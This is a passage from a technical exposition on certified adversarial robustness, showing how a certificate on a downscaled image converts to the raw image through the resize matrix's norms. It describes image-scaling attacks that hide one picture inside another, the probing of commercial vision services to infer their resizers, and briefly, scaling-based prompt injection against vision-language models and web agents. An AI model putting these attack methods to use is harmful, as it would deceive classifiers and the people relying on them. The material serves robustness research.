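# What a robustness certificate on a downscaled image says about the raw image

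## Certified networks and image resizing

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier gives the same label to every picture within a stated distance of a particular one. Researchers began looking for such proofs after the discovery, around 2013, of adversarial examples, which are pictures that the network gets wrong even though a person can hardly tell them from correctly classified ones. Most of the early defences were heuristic, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, recount how stronger attacks later broke many of them. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety because the next one may succeed, whereas a certificate covers every change up to its stated size, however the attacker finds it.

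The proof applies to the array of numbers that enters the network. In most systems, other software produces that array by shrinking the original image, because a phone photograph may be thousands of pixels wide while the network accepts only 224 × 224. The proof does not cover this resizing step.

### What a certificate proves

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to an input x. A certificate of radius ε at x is a proof that

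f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in some agreed norm. The number ε is the certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that such a proof makes a label stable and does nothing to make it correct. If the network confidently takes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees "dog" throughout the neighbourhood. The usual score for a certified network therefore combines the two. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which it also has a certificate of at least that radius.

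The certified radius ε is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. The true distance may be much larger, and the method may be too weak to prove it. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call a certificate sound but not complete, meaning that a certified picture is stable but an uncertified one is not necessarily vulnerable. They also note that a deployed system receives only the picture that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. Because distance is symmetric, if the picture that arrived is certified to radius ε and the original lies within ε of it, the two have the same label.

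### Measuring the size of a change

The meaning of "within a stated distance" depends on how distance is measured, and researchers use several measures. For example, in a three-pixel image, the change δ = (3, −4, 0) brightens the first pixel by 3 grey levels, darkens the second by 4 and leaves the third unchanged.

- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, here 4.
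- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes with their signs dropped, 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that change at all, here 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, because doubling δ leaves it at 2.)

A guarantee in one norm does not necessarily hold at the same radius in another. The change (4, 4, 4) has an ℓ∞ norm of 4, like the change above, but its ℓ2 norm is about 6.9. The change (5, 0, 0) has the same ℓ2 norm as the change above but a larger ℓ∞ norm. For an array of d numbers, the ℓ2 norm is at least as large as the ℓ∞ norm and at most √d times as large. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, 150,528 in all, so √d is about 388.

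Published radii look tiny because papers usually rescale pixel values so that black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Cohen and colleagues work out that on this scale, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 grey levels, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. A certificate of that radius therefore covers large changes to a few pixels, but if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 numbers, it covers only about two thirds of a grey level in each.

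### Two families of method

Deterministic methods use the network's weights to compute a guaranteed limit on how much its output can change for a given change in its input. The method that needs the least computation uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change. Brau and colleagues give the resulting ℓ2 radius as the gap between the two highest class scores divided by √2·L, so a gap of 0.5 in a network with L = 1 certifies a radius of about 0.35. Randomized smoothing instead classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, takes the majority answer, and derives a radius from the size of the majority.

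ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is the standard hard test for both deterministic and smoothing methods. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reaches a certified accuracy of 22.4% at ℓ2 radius 1 with a deterministic method and a network of two billion parameters. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reaches 48.0% at the same radius with smoothing. The two figures are not fully comparable, because *Dual Randomized Smoothing* builds on large pretrained models and its guarantee is probabilistic. It uses 10,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepts a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even the higher figure leaves more than half of the test pictures without a correct label certified at radius 1.

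### Why a resizer runs first

Many networks accept only one size of input. Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give as examples VGG19, which takes 224 × 224 pixels, and Inception V3 and V4, which take 299 × 299. Pictures in the wild are mostly larger, so a resizer has to shrink them. The picture as the system receives it is the raw image, and the small array that comes out of the resizer is the resized tensor. The scale factor β is the raw side length divided by the resized side length. A raw image of 1120 × 1120 pixels that ends up at 224 × 224 has β = 5, and each resized pixel stands in for 25 raw ones. (An image that is not square has one β per direction.)

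All the common resizers work on the same plan. Each resized pixel is a weighted sum of raw pixels, with weights that depend on position and never on what the picture shows. A single row is enough to see it. Suppose the raw row has eight pixels and the resized row two, so β = 4. The weights then fit into a matrix L with two rows, one per resized pixel, and eight columns, one per raw pixel:

```
nearest-neighbour        0   0   1   0   0   0   0   0
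                         0   0   0   0   0   0   1   0

bilinear, fixed width    0  1/2 1/2  0   0   0   0   0
                         0   0   0   0   0  1/2 1/2  0

area                    1/4 1/4 1/4 1/4  0   0   0   0
                         0   0   0   0  1/4 1/4 1/4 1/4
```

When eight raw pixels are reduced to two, nearest-neighbour resizing copies the third and seventh and ignores the other six. Fixed-width bilinear resizing averages two pixels out of each block of four, and area resizing averages all four. In every case the weights for each output pixel add up to 1, so a uniformly grey picture stays the same grey.

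For a full image the libraries do this twice, first along the rows and then along the columns. If X is the raw image as a grid of numbers and D the resized one, then

D = L · X · R,

where L combines raw rows and R combines raw columns. For a square image R is L turned on its side. The weight of the raw pixel in row a and column b within the resized pixel in row i and column j is the product L[i, a] · R[b, j]. Shrink an 8 × 8 image to 2 × 2 with the fixed-width bilinear weights above, and each resized pixel is the sum of four raw pixels with weight 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 each. With area weights it is the sum of sixteen pixels at 1/16 each. Over the whole image nearest-neighbour resizing reads 4 of the 64 raw pixels, fixed-width bilinear reads 16, and area reads all 64.

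The same operation can also be written as a single matrix. If we stack the columns of the raw image into one long vector x, and do the same for the resized tensor, then the resized tensor is Ax, where A = Rᵀ ⊗ L is called the resize matrix. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of Rᵀ with a copy of L multiplied by that entry. In the small example, A has 4 rows and 64 columns. For 1120 pixels down to 224, A has 50,176 rows and 1,254,400 columns for each colour channel, or about 63 billion entries, nearly all zero. Storing A in full would be wasteful, since L has only about 250,000 entries. A is useful in proofs because multiplying by it describes everything the resizer does except rounding to whole grey levels.

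### Kernels and their widths

The rows of L in the example are shifted copies of one pattern of weights, called the kernel. To compute resized pixel p, the resizer centres the kernel near position p·β in the raw row (libraries differ by a constant offset), multiplies each raw pixel under the kernel by the weight at that position, and adds the products. For the next resized pixel, it shifts the same kernel by β raw pixels. The kernel width w is the number of raw pixels the kernel spans along one axis.

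Quiring and colleagues examined the source code of the imaging libraries OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0 and recorded the width of every kernel.

| Method | How it weights raw pixels | w in OpenCV | w in TensorFlow | w in Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | Copies the one pixel closest to the centre | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | Weights fall off in a straight line from the centre | 2 | 2 | 2β |
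| Bicubic | Weights follow a cubic curve that dips below zero | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | Weights follow a damped wave, some of them negative | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area | Plain average, all weights equal | β | β | β |

Where the table gives a kernel's width as a plain number, the kernel is fixed-width, meaning it spans the same small number of raw pixels however large the raw image is. Once β exceeds w, the kernel skips some raw pixels between one position and the next, and no resized pixel depends on them. For a square image, Quiring and colleagues bound the share of raw pixels that a resizer reads by (w/β)². At β = 5 this is 4% for nearest-neighbour, at most 16% for fixed-width bilinear and at most 64% for fixed-width bicubic, while OpenCV's Lanczos kernel, with w = 8, is wide enough to leave no gaps. At β = 10 the four methods read at most 1%, 4%, 16% and 64% respectively. Whoever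 supplies the raw image chooses its size, and therefore β.

The other widths grow with β. These kernels are called antialiased, and they reach essentially every raw pixel at any scale. Aliasing occurs when a fine pattern is sampled at points too far apart and appears in the samples as a different, coarser pattern. Averaging over a wide enough window before sampling suppresses it. In Pillow the windows also overlap. For the eight-pixel row, its bilinear weights for the first resized pixel are 5, 7, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0 and 0, all divided by 28, and those for the second are the mirror image. The four middle pixels therefore contribute to both resized pixels, whereas in area resizing each raw pixel contributes to only one.

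The name of a method is therefore not enough to identify A. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, the deep-learning frameworks Caffe (which resized with OpenCV), PyTorch (with Pillow) and TensorFlow (with its own code) all used "bilinear" by default. At β = 5, the default kernel spanned 2 raw pixels per axis in Caffe and TensorFlow and 10 in PyTorch. A network certified on 224 × 224 tensors could receive images resized by any of the three with no change to its certificate.

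### The question for the raw image

Suppose that the network has a certificate of ℓ2 radius 0.5 at the resized tensor Ax, that β = 5, and that an attacker turns one pixel of a greyscale raw image from black to white. This changes the raw image by 1 in ℓ2 norm. Area resizing divides the change by 25, so the resized tensor moves by 0.04, well within the certified radius. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies 4% of the raw pixels and skips the rest. If the attacked pixel is one of those copied, the resized tensor moves by 1, twice the certified radius; otherwise it does not move.

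In general, the attacker adds a change δ to the raw image x, and the network receives the resized result, Ax + Aδ. The certificate limits the size of Aδ, but the change that the attacker makes and a person might notice is δ. Quiring and colleagues observe that scaling attacks, in which a raw image turns into a different picture when downscaled, would succeed even against a network that is robust to adversarial examples. Which changes to the raw image, then, does a certificate on the resized tensor prove harmless?

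## How a bound on the resized tensor converts to the raw image

A certificate on the resized tensor covers a raw change δ whenever the resized version of that change, Aδ, is no larger than the certified radius ε. This follows from the linearity of A, since the network receives Ax + Aδ. All the raw changes that pass this test make up the safe raw set:

{δ : ‖Aδ‖ ≤ ε}

(Papers differ on whether a certificate covers a change of size exactly ε, but no figure below depends on it.)

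You can check a particular change by resizing it and measuring the result. But people usually want a single raw radius r such that every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r is safe. If pixel values had no limits, the largest such r would be ε/‖A‖.

### The rule and its proof

The operator norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can multiply the norm of a change, or the maximum of ‖Aδ‖/‖δ‖ over all non-zero δ. If raw and resized changes are measured in the same norm, the largest ball inside the safe raw set has radius ε/‖A‖.

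First, every change in the ball is safe. If ‖δ‖ ≤ ε/‖A‖, then ‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖A‖·‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Second, no larger ball fits inside the safe raw set. Some change u of length 1 reaches the maximum, so ‖Au‖ = ‖A‖. For any r greater than ε/‖A‖, the change δ = ru has length r, but ‖Aδ‖ = r‖A‖ > ε, so it lies outside the safe raw set.

With ‖A‖ = 1/5 and ε = 0.5, for instance, the raw radius is 2.5.

The first step of the proof works for any two-stage system. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) applies it to a network cut in two. The paper certifies the second part by randomized smoothing, then divides the radius by L, the Lipschitz constant of the first part. (The printed theorem defines L as the Lipschitz constant of the second part, but its proof uses the first.) The Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, and a loose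 estimate makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, so the paper builds the first part from layers that preserve length, which makes L = 1. A resizer avoids this problem because it is linear and its Lipschitz constant is exactly ‖A‖. Dividing by ‖A‖ gives a valid radius, and the second step of the proof shows that no larger radius would be valid for the whole ball.

*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) treats resizing this way. It studies a cloud service that turns a client's image into a feature vector, which the client then classifies. The client certifies the classifier on feature vectors, and the service converts the resulting radius into a radius on the image. If the image has the wrong size, the service rescales it by bilinear interpolation, which Qu and colleagues write as a matrix and add to the front of the network as a linear layer. The converted radius therefore applies to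 the image as the client sent it.

### Computing ‖A‖

The value of ‖A‖ depends on the norm.

For **ℓ2**, the operator norm is the largest singular value of A, where the singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches changes along a particular set of perpendicular directions. Since resizing computes L·X·R, the norm of A is the product of the two one-axis norms, ‖A‖ = ‖L‖·‖R‖. This product is an upper bound because multiplying by L lengthens a grid of numbers by at most a factor of ‖L‖, and multiplying by R by at most ‖R‖. The grid vu reaches the bound if v is the column that L stretches most and u is the row that R stretches most. For a square image, ‖L‖ = ‖R‖, so ‖A‖ = ‖L‖². When resizing from 1120 to 224 pixels per side, ‖A‖ is therefore the largest eigenvalue of the 224 × 224 matrix LLᵀ.

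In the **ℓ∞** norm, the operator norm ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. An attacker reaches it by moving every raw pixel by the same amount, up where its weight in that row is positive and down where it is negative. If no weight is negative, each resized pixel is a weighted average of raw pixels and ‖A‖ = 1. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for photographs whose owners add a small disturbance that they want to survive resizing and spoil later editing by AI. The paper also shows that block averaging gives no protection in this norm. If each value of a desired resized change is repeated over its whole block, the raw change has the same ℓ∞ size and averaging returns exactly the desired change.

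For the ℓ1 norm, the operator norm of A is its largest absolute column sum. Each column of A contains the weights of one raw pixel in all the resized pixels, so the worst case is a change to only the raw pixel whose weights have the largest absolute sum.

Colour doesn't change any of these norms, because the resizer processes each of the three channels separately and in the same way. Multiplying all tensor values by a constant after resizing, such as by 255 to convert a 0–1 scale to 0–255, doesn't change the raw radius either, because ε and ‖A‖ grow by the same factor.

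Raising every raw pixel by c raises every resized pixel by c, because the weights add up to 1. There are β² times as many raw pixels as resized ones, so the ratio ‖Aδ‖/‖δ‖ for this change is 1/β in ℓ2, 1 in ℓ∞ and 1/β² in ℓ1. Every resizer's norm is at least this large, so the raw radius is at most βε in ℓ2, ε in ℓ∞ and β²ε in ℓ1.

Qu and colleagues estimate the ℓ2 norm during training with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector converges to the direction of greatest stretch. An approximate value is good enough for training. But the method approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives too small a norm and too large a radius. The inequality ‖A‖₂ ≤ √(‖A‖₁·‖A‖∞) is a safe alternative because it bounds the norm from above, and it needs only row and column sums.

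The other shortcut makes the radius too small. To convert a radius, the service in *REaaS* bounds the movement of each feature separately, then combines the bounds as if all the features could reach their limits together. Applied to a resizer alone, this assumes the attacker can use the whole budget on every resized pixel at once. The true norm for nearest-neighbour resizing to a 224 × 224 colour tensor is 1, but this method would give √150,528, or about 388. The resulting radius would be valid but too small to be much use.

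### Eight pixels to two

The row of eight raw pixels from the introduction is small enough to work through by hand, whether the resizer samples the third and seventh pixels or averages each block of four.

For sampling, LLᵀ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the ℓ2 norm is 1. Each row and each nonzero column holds a single 1, so the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are also 1. For averaging, each diagonal entry of LLᵀ is 4 · (1/4)² = 1/4 and the rest are zero, so the ℓ2 norm is √(1/4) = 1/2. Each row adds up to 1 and each column to 1/4, so the ℓ∞ norm is 1 and the ℓ1 norm is 1/4.

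| Norm | Sampling: ‖L‖ | Sampling: raw radius | Averaging: ‖L‖ | Averaging: raw radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1 | ε | 1/2 | 2ε |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | ε | 1 | ε |
| ℓ1 | 1 | ε | 1/4 | 4ε |
| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 1 | ε | 1 | ε |

In the last row, ε is a whole number of pixels, and the "norm" is the number of resized pixels that one raw pixel can change.

For averaging in ℓ2, the worst change of length 2 is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which moves the resized row by (1, 0), a change of length 1. If an attacker puts the same length into one pixel, as in (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the resized row moves by only 0.5. Against sampling, an attacker does best by putting the whole change into the third or seventh pixel.

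When an 8 × 8 image is reduced to 2 × 2, the norm of the full resize is the square of the one-axis norm. Sampling has norm 1 in ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, while averaging has norm 1/4 in ℓ2, 1 in ℓ∞ and 1/16 in ℓ1. The averaging norms are the smallest possible under the uniform-brightening argument.

### Changed pixels and patches

Some certificates limit how many pixels change but not by how much. Their conversion depends on k, the largest number of resized pixels that one raw pixel can affect, which is the largest number of non-zero entries in any column of A. If the certificate covers changes to any m resized pixels, it covers changes to any m/k raw pixels, rounded down.

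Kernel positions are β raw pixels apart, so along each axis a kernel of width w covers a given raw pixel at no more than w/β positions, rounded up. Squaring that number to account for both axes gives k. It is 1 for nearest-neighbour resizing and for block averaging with whole-number β. For antialiased kernels, it is at most 4 for bilinear, 16 for bicubic and 36 for three-lobe Lanczos (width 6β). A certificate against ten changed pixels in the resized image therefore covers ten changed raw pixels under block averaging and none under antialiased bicubic.

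A patch certificate covers any change inside a small square, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) study squares of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels at random places in 32 × 32 images. A full certificate for such a square would guarantee the label whatever colours fill it.

Suppose that a certificate covers a p × p patch anywhere on the resized tensor. Along one axis, a raw patch of q pixels touches a kernel position if the two overlap by at least one pixel. That leaves q + w − 1 possible starting points for the kernel, and since actual positions lie β apart, at most (q + w − 1)/β of them, rounded up, touch the patch. This number must not exceed p. For whole-number β, then, the certificate covers every raw patch of side

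q = pβ − w + 1.

If a 32 × 32 tensor came from a 160 × 160 raw image (β = 5), a certificate for every 6 × 6 patch would convert as follows.

| Kernel | w | Resized pixels one raw pixel can touch | Raw patch covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 30 × 30 |
| Block average | 5 | 1 | 26 × 26 |
| Antialiased bilinear | 10 | 4 | 21 × 21 |
| Antialiased bicubic | 20 | 16 | 11 × 11 |
| Lanczos, three lobes | 30 | 36 | 1 × 1 |

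The wide kernels do worst for patch certificates, although averaging does better than sampling in ℓ2. Under a patch certificate, a resized pixel counts as lost however little it changes, so spreading a change thinly over many pixels only weakens the guarantee.

If the certificate covers only one known position, the attacker's patch must sit at the matching place in the raw image, and its side can grow to (p + 1)β − w. For block averaging, this gives a 30 × 30 patch, which covers exactly 36 blocks of raw pixels.

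### The shape of the safe raw set

The safe raw set is what Björklund and colleagues call a preimage, the set of all inputs that a function maps into a given set of outputs. The exact preimage is intractable to compute for a neural network, so they approximate it. For a resizer, the single condition ‖Aδ‖ ≤ ε describes it completely.

The set of safe raw changes is far larger than the ball of radius ε/‖A‖. The null space of A consists of the raw changes that leave the resized tensor unchanged, and adding any of these, however large, to a safe change keeps it safe. In the eight-pixel row, the null space for sampling consists of all changes confined to the six unread pixels, while the null space for averaging consists of all changes that sum to zero within each block, such as (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both have six dimensions. Downscaling from 1120 to 224 pixels per side produces one resized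 value for every 25 raw values, so the null space contains at least 96% of the raw dimensions, whichever kernel the resizer uses.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) proves the corresponding result for a different linear first stage. The method projects each image onto the principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most, and applies randomized smoothing to the projected values. The certified region is a ball in the projected space "extruded" along the projection's null space, just as a disc extruded along a line makes a cylinder.

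For a resizer, the cross-section in ℓ2 is an ellipsoid with half-axes ε/σ₁, ε/σ₂ and so on, where the σ's are the singular values of A. Pillow's bilinear weights for the eight-pixel row have singular values of about 0.508 and 0.381. The half-axis is therefore about 1.97ε for changes that brighten both resized pixels equally and 2.62ε for changes that brighten one and darken the other. The rule ε/‖A‖ always gives the shortest half-axis.

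The certified region has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues measure only the part inside the cube of possible pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, they kept 450 dimensions. The median certified volume was 10⁻³¹⁷⁵, compared with 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ for ordinary smoothing, and accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 85.8%. The radii in the projected space were similar to those of ordinary smoothing in the full space, so nearly all of the gain in volume came from the null space, and the shortest distance out of the region hardly changed. Volume is therefore a poor guide to security against an attacker who can choose the direction of a change, because the shortest distance is what matters to that attacker.

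The extra volume still has some value. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked a network that lacked the projection, using only changes from such a null space. Their success rates were comparable to a standard attack's, but their changes were roughly four times as large in ℓ∞ norm. A projection removes such changes before they reach the network, as a resizer removes those in its own null space. But they chose their null space so that it holds little of what distinguishes one photograph from another. The library's kernel determines a resizer's null space, which may contain changes that a person would say make a different picture.

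### Harmless changes that the rule misses

Every change in the safe raw set is harmless, but a change outside it may be harmless too. One reason is that the certificate can understate how robust the classifier is. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, even though its certified radius at one input is arbitrarily close to zero. Dividing that radius by ‖A‖ gives a radius for the raw image that also understates the robustness.

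Another reason is a mismatch between the network and the resizer, which shows up even when the certificate is perfect. Take a classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of w·z + b, where z is the resized tensor. Its exact ℓ2 distance to a change of label is ε = |w·z + b|/‖w‖, and Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing certifies precisely this distance. Put a resizer in front, and the whole system is again a linear classifier, now with weights Aᵀw on the raw pixels. Its exact raw distance is

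ε · ‖w‖/‖Aᵀw‖,

which is never less than ε/‖A‖. The two are equal only if the direction in which the classifier is weakest is also one that the resizer passes on most strongly. With sampling or block averaging at whole-number β all the singular values are equal, so they always coincide. With overlapping kernels they usually do not.

The limits on pixel values also restrict the attacker, who can't brighten a white pixel or darken a black one. Suppose eight raw pixels alternate between black and white, and the resizer averages them in blocks of four. Without the limits, the smallest ℓ2 change that brightens a resized pixel by a given amount would raise all four pixels in its block equally. But two of them are already white, so the attacker can raise only the two black ones. Raising those by t is an ℓ2 change of t√2 and moves the average by t/2, a ratio of 0.354 instead of 0.5. Darkening gives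 the same ratio, since only the two white pixels can be darkened. The safe raw radius for this row is therefore 2.83ε, while the general rule gives 2ε. The rule is still valid for every image, but it underestimates the safe radius for some.

### The smallest raw change that produces a wanted result

An attacker has the reverse problem. Given a change t that they want to see on the resized tensor, what is the smallest raw change δ with Aδ = t? In ℓ2, if the rows of A are linearly independent, the answer is

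δ = A⁺t, where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix A⁺ is called the pseudo-inverse. Multiplying δ = A⁺t by A gives t, so δ is a solution. Any other solution has the form A⁺t + n, where n is in the null space of A. Since A⁺t is a combination of rows of A, and every row is perpendicular to the null space, the squared length of A⁺t + n is ‖A⁺t‖² + ‖n‖². The shortest solution is therefore A⁺t, where n = 0.

Suppose the attacker wants to brighten the first pixel of the resized row by 0.6 and darken the second by 0.3. Then t = (0.6, −0.3), which has length 0.67.

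- Against sampling, δ = (0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, −0.3, 0), also of length 0.67.
- Against averaging, δ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3), of length 1.34.

The second answer repeats each wanted value over its block, as Guo and colleagues do for ℓ∞. For a whole image with wanted change T, the smallest raw change is L⁺·T·R⁺, so the attacker again needs only the two small matrices.

The smallest raw change that produces a change t in the resized tensor is A⁺t. Its norm lies between ‖t‖/σ_max and ‖t‖/σ_min, where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of A. If a known t changes the label on the resized tensor, and A⁺t keeps the raw pixels within their limits, the true raw robustness is at most ‖A⁺t‖. This upper bound can be compared with the certificate's lower bound, ε/σ_max.

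The scaling attack that Quiring and colleagues study is a constrained version of the same problem. They minimise the squared ℓ2 length of the raw change while keeping every raw pixel between 0 and 255, but each resized pixel only has to be within a tolerance of its target. This needs a numerical solver, and when it finds no solution, they loosen the tolerance in steps from 1 grey level to 50. The pixel limits never matter when the resizer samples, because each pixel it reads takes the target's value. When the resizer averages, the required change can exceed the limits. For example, adding 0.6 to a pixel at 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale would take it past white. When that happens, the pseudo-inverse gives only a lower bound on the length of an exact solution.

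### Total size and size per pixel

An ℓ2 radius measures a total over all pixels, so the same radius is a weaker guarantee on a larger image. Cohen and colleagues call a fixed radius "less impressive" at 224 × 224 than at 56 × 56. Dividing the ℓ2 norm by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change, which removes the effect of image size.

If a perturbation of size ε = 0.5 is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour tensor, each value changes by 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.33 grey levels on a 0–255 scale. For a 1120 × 1120 raw image, the raw radius is also 0.5 when ‖A‖ = 1. Spread over the raw image's 3,763,200 values, that radius allows a change of only 0.066 grey levels per value. If ‖A‖ = 1/5, the raw radius is 2.5 and the change per value is again 0.33 grey levels.

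The ratio between the two scales is β‖A‖, with ‖A‖ in the ℓ2 norm. This root-mean-square amplification is the largest factor by which the resizer can increase the root-mean-square change. The β appears because the raw image has β² times as many values as the resized one. (For a single row the factor is √β instead, so the amplification in the eight-pixel example is 2 for sampling and 1 for averaging.) Since ‖A‖ is never below 1/β, the amplification is never below 1, so a resizer that averages can preserve the per-pixel guarantee but no resizer can improve it.

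Per-pixel size is also the fairer comparison with a network that reads larger images directly. Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution images stay recognisable under stronger noise, so smoothing can use a larger σ and certify a larger radius. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) reports a related experiment on images resized to 32, 48 and 64 pixels a side. The noise and the ℓ2 radius used in training both increased in proportion to the side, with the radius going from 0.435 to 0.6525 to 0.87. Each radius equals 2 grey levels root-mean-square at its image size, and the curves of certified accuracy behaved similarly at all three sizes. A raw radius that grows with β is thus roughly what one could hope for from a larger network input, and a raw radius that stays at ε is smaller by a factor of β.

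Sampling does not have to lose this factor if the system uses all the samples. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) split an image into two smaller ones with no pixels in common, smooth a classifier on each, and add the two sets of class probabilities. (Sun and colleagues use the name "dual randomized smoothing" for a different method.) To change the prediction, an attacker needs perturbations of the two halves whose lengths add up to at least the sum of the certified radii, R₁ + R₂. The total perturbation is smallest when the two lengths are equal, which gives a certified radius of (R₁ + R₂)/√2 on the original image. If each half has a radius of 0.5, the original has a radius of about 0.71. Because the original has twice as many pixels as each half, the certified root-mean-square change per pixel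 is the same.

The order of conversion matters when the norm changes as well. Suppose the network has an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5, but the raw guarantee should be in ℓ∞, which limits the change to each pixel. Dividing the certificate by 388 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.33 grey levels on the resized tensor. With non-negative weights the ℓ∞ norm of A is 1, so the raw guarantee is also 0.33 grey levels in every pixel, for both sampling and averaging. Converting through the resizer in ℓ2 first and then dividing by 1,940 also gives a valid guarantee, but for sampling it is only 0.066 grey levels, five times weaker.

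### Quoting the resized radius as a raw radius

People sometimes quote a network's certified radius ε as if it applied to the raw image. This is valid in a given norm if ‖A‖ is at most 1, because the ball of radius ε then fits inside the ball of radius ε/‖A‖. The quoted radius may understate the protection, as it does for averaging in ℓ2, and it does not give the size of the perturbation per pixel.

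If ‖A‖ is greater than 1, a certificate of radius ε on the resized tensor does not prove robustness at radius ε on the raw image, because some raw changes smaller than ε move the resized tensor by more than ε. The simplest case is a raw image smaller than the resized tensor. Enlarging 112 pixels to 224 makes β = 1/2, so the ℓ2 norm of A is at least 2, and a certificate of 0.5 covers a raw radius of at most 0.25. When the resizer shrinks the image, negative weights can still push the ℓ∞ norm above 1. A cubic kernel that weights four neighbouring pixels by −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 has an absolute row sum of 1.25, or about 1.56 over both axes. An ℓ∞ certificate of 4 grey levels on the resized tensor then guarantees only 2.56 on the raw image.

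## Nearest-neighbour and fixed-width bilinear resizing

Nearest-neighbour resizing has an ℓ2 norm of 1, so a certificate of radius ε on the resized tensor also holds at radius ε on the raw image. For fixed-width bilinear resizing, the certified radius on the raw image is at least ε. An attacker can still use either resizer to hide a picture of a wolf inside a picture of a sheep, so that the network receives the wolf when a person sees the sheep.

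### The wolf in the sheep

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) published the first examples in the preprint *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. They gave a sample program from the Caffe framework a raw image of 672 × 224 pixels that looked like a sheep. The program shrank the image to 224 × 224, and the network correctly labelled the result "white wolf", because the shrunken image showed a wolf. They explain the trick with a 4 × 4 image reduced to 2 × 2 by nearest-neighbour resizing. Only four of the sixteen raw pixels reach the output, so an attacker can put the wolf in those four and the sheep in the other twelve.

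In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) automated the attack. It worked on the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizers of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, although the 2017 preprint had suggested bicubic as a safer choice. They also attacked image-recognition services run by Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. To find out how each service resized its images, they sent probe images containing hidden animals, each visible only at one input size and with one resizing method. With four animals per probe, 150 probes were enough to test every combination of 100 sizes and six resizers.

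They then hid a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for every photograph, and Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. The photographs measured only 800 × 600 pixels, and a fixed-width bilinear resizer reads about 42% of the raw pixels when it shrinks a photograph of that size to 224 × 224, the size inferred for Aliyun and Tencent. A person might well have noticed the sheep as a result, but the experiment scored only the services' answers.

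Quiring and colleagues traced the attack to the two quantities that set the share of raw pixels a resizer reads, the scale factor β and the kernel width w. In one demonstration they hid a cat at β = 4 using kernels of width 1, 2 and 4, for which the bound (w/β)² on that share is 6%, 25% and 100%. All three attack images became the cat when downscaled. At full size, the cat was invisible at w = 1 and showed through at w = 2, and at w = 4 the attack had to alter every pixel. The attacker controlled the whole resized tensor in each case, and the kernel width affected only how much of the raw image had to change.

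Changes to a small share of the pixels are hard to see because, from far enough away, the eye blends neighbouring pixels. As a rough model, a person sees the average of each β × β block. If the attacker changes a fraction (w/β)² of the block's pixels by some amount, the average moves by that fraction of the amount. For nearest-neighbour sampling (w = 1) at β = 5, a person looking at the raw image therefore sees the hidden picture at about 4% of its contrast.

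*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) extends the idea by hiding content that vision-language models recover from a 64 × 64 version of an image but not from the 512 × 512 original.

### The smallest change that replaces the picture

Let x be the raw image the attacker starts from and y the picture that the network should receive. Both Xiao and colleagues and Quiring and colleagues look for the raw change δ that solves

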